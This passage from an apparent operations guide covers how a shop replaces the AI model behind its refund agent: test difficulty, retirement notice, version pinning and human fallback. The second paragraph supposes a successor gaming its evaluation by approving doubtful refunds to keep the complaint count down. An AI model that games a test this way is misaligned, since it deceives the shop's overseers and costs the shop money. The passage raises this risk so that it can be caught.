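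These problems affect the refund agent less than most agents. Its decisions are short, an employee can check one in minutes, and the shop has thousands of real examples. A company whose agent spends days on a software project has fewer examples, and each takes much longer to judge. High reliability is also hard to measure, even when the tasks are clear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring horizons at a 99% success rate would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

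A successor might cheat even on a test of refund handling. For example, it might learn that the test counts complaints and approve doubtful claims to avoid them. The shop should therefore read a sample of the successor's work as well as its scores.

### When the old model disappears

A shop can keep its current model or skip versions only if the supplier allows it. A shop that had built its agent on whichever model the Gemini app offered, and needed four weeks to qualify Argon, would have had only three weeks of independent work before Neon replaced Argon. Customers who use a supplier's API may be able to keep a version longer, depending on the supplier's terms.

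The shop can work out how much notice it needs before a model's retirement. If a full trial takes one week and supervised work takes three, four weeks is enough only if the successor passes the first time. If it fails, two weeks of corrections and a second four-week attempt bring the total to ten weeks. The shop should try to get at least that much notice in its contract, and begin testing a possible successor before it receives notice.

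The shop should also name an exact model version in its settings and record that version with every decision. Vyas and colleagues warn that a supplier's model may still change without notice, so the shop could rerun a small set of old requests every day to check for unexpected differences. A model on the shop's own computers changes only when the shop updates it, but it may be less capable for the same cost.

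If the incumbent becomes unavailable before a successor qualifies, the shop has no approved agent. Employees would then have to approve every refund until the tests were complete, because the deadline is not evidence that the successor is safe. At one minute each, 10,000 requests a month would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. The shop should know who would do that work before it depends on the agent.
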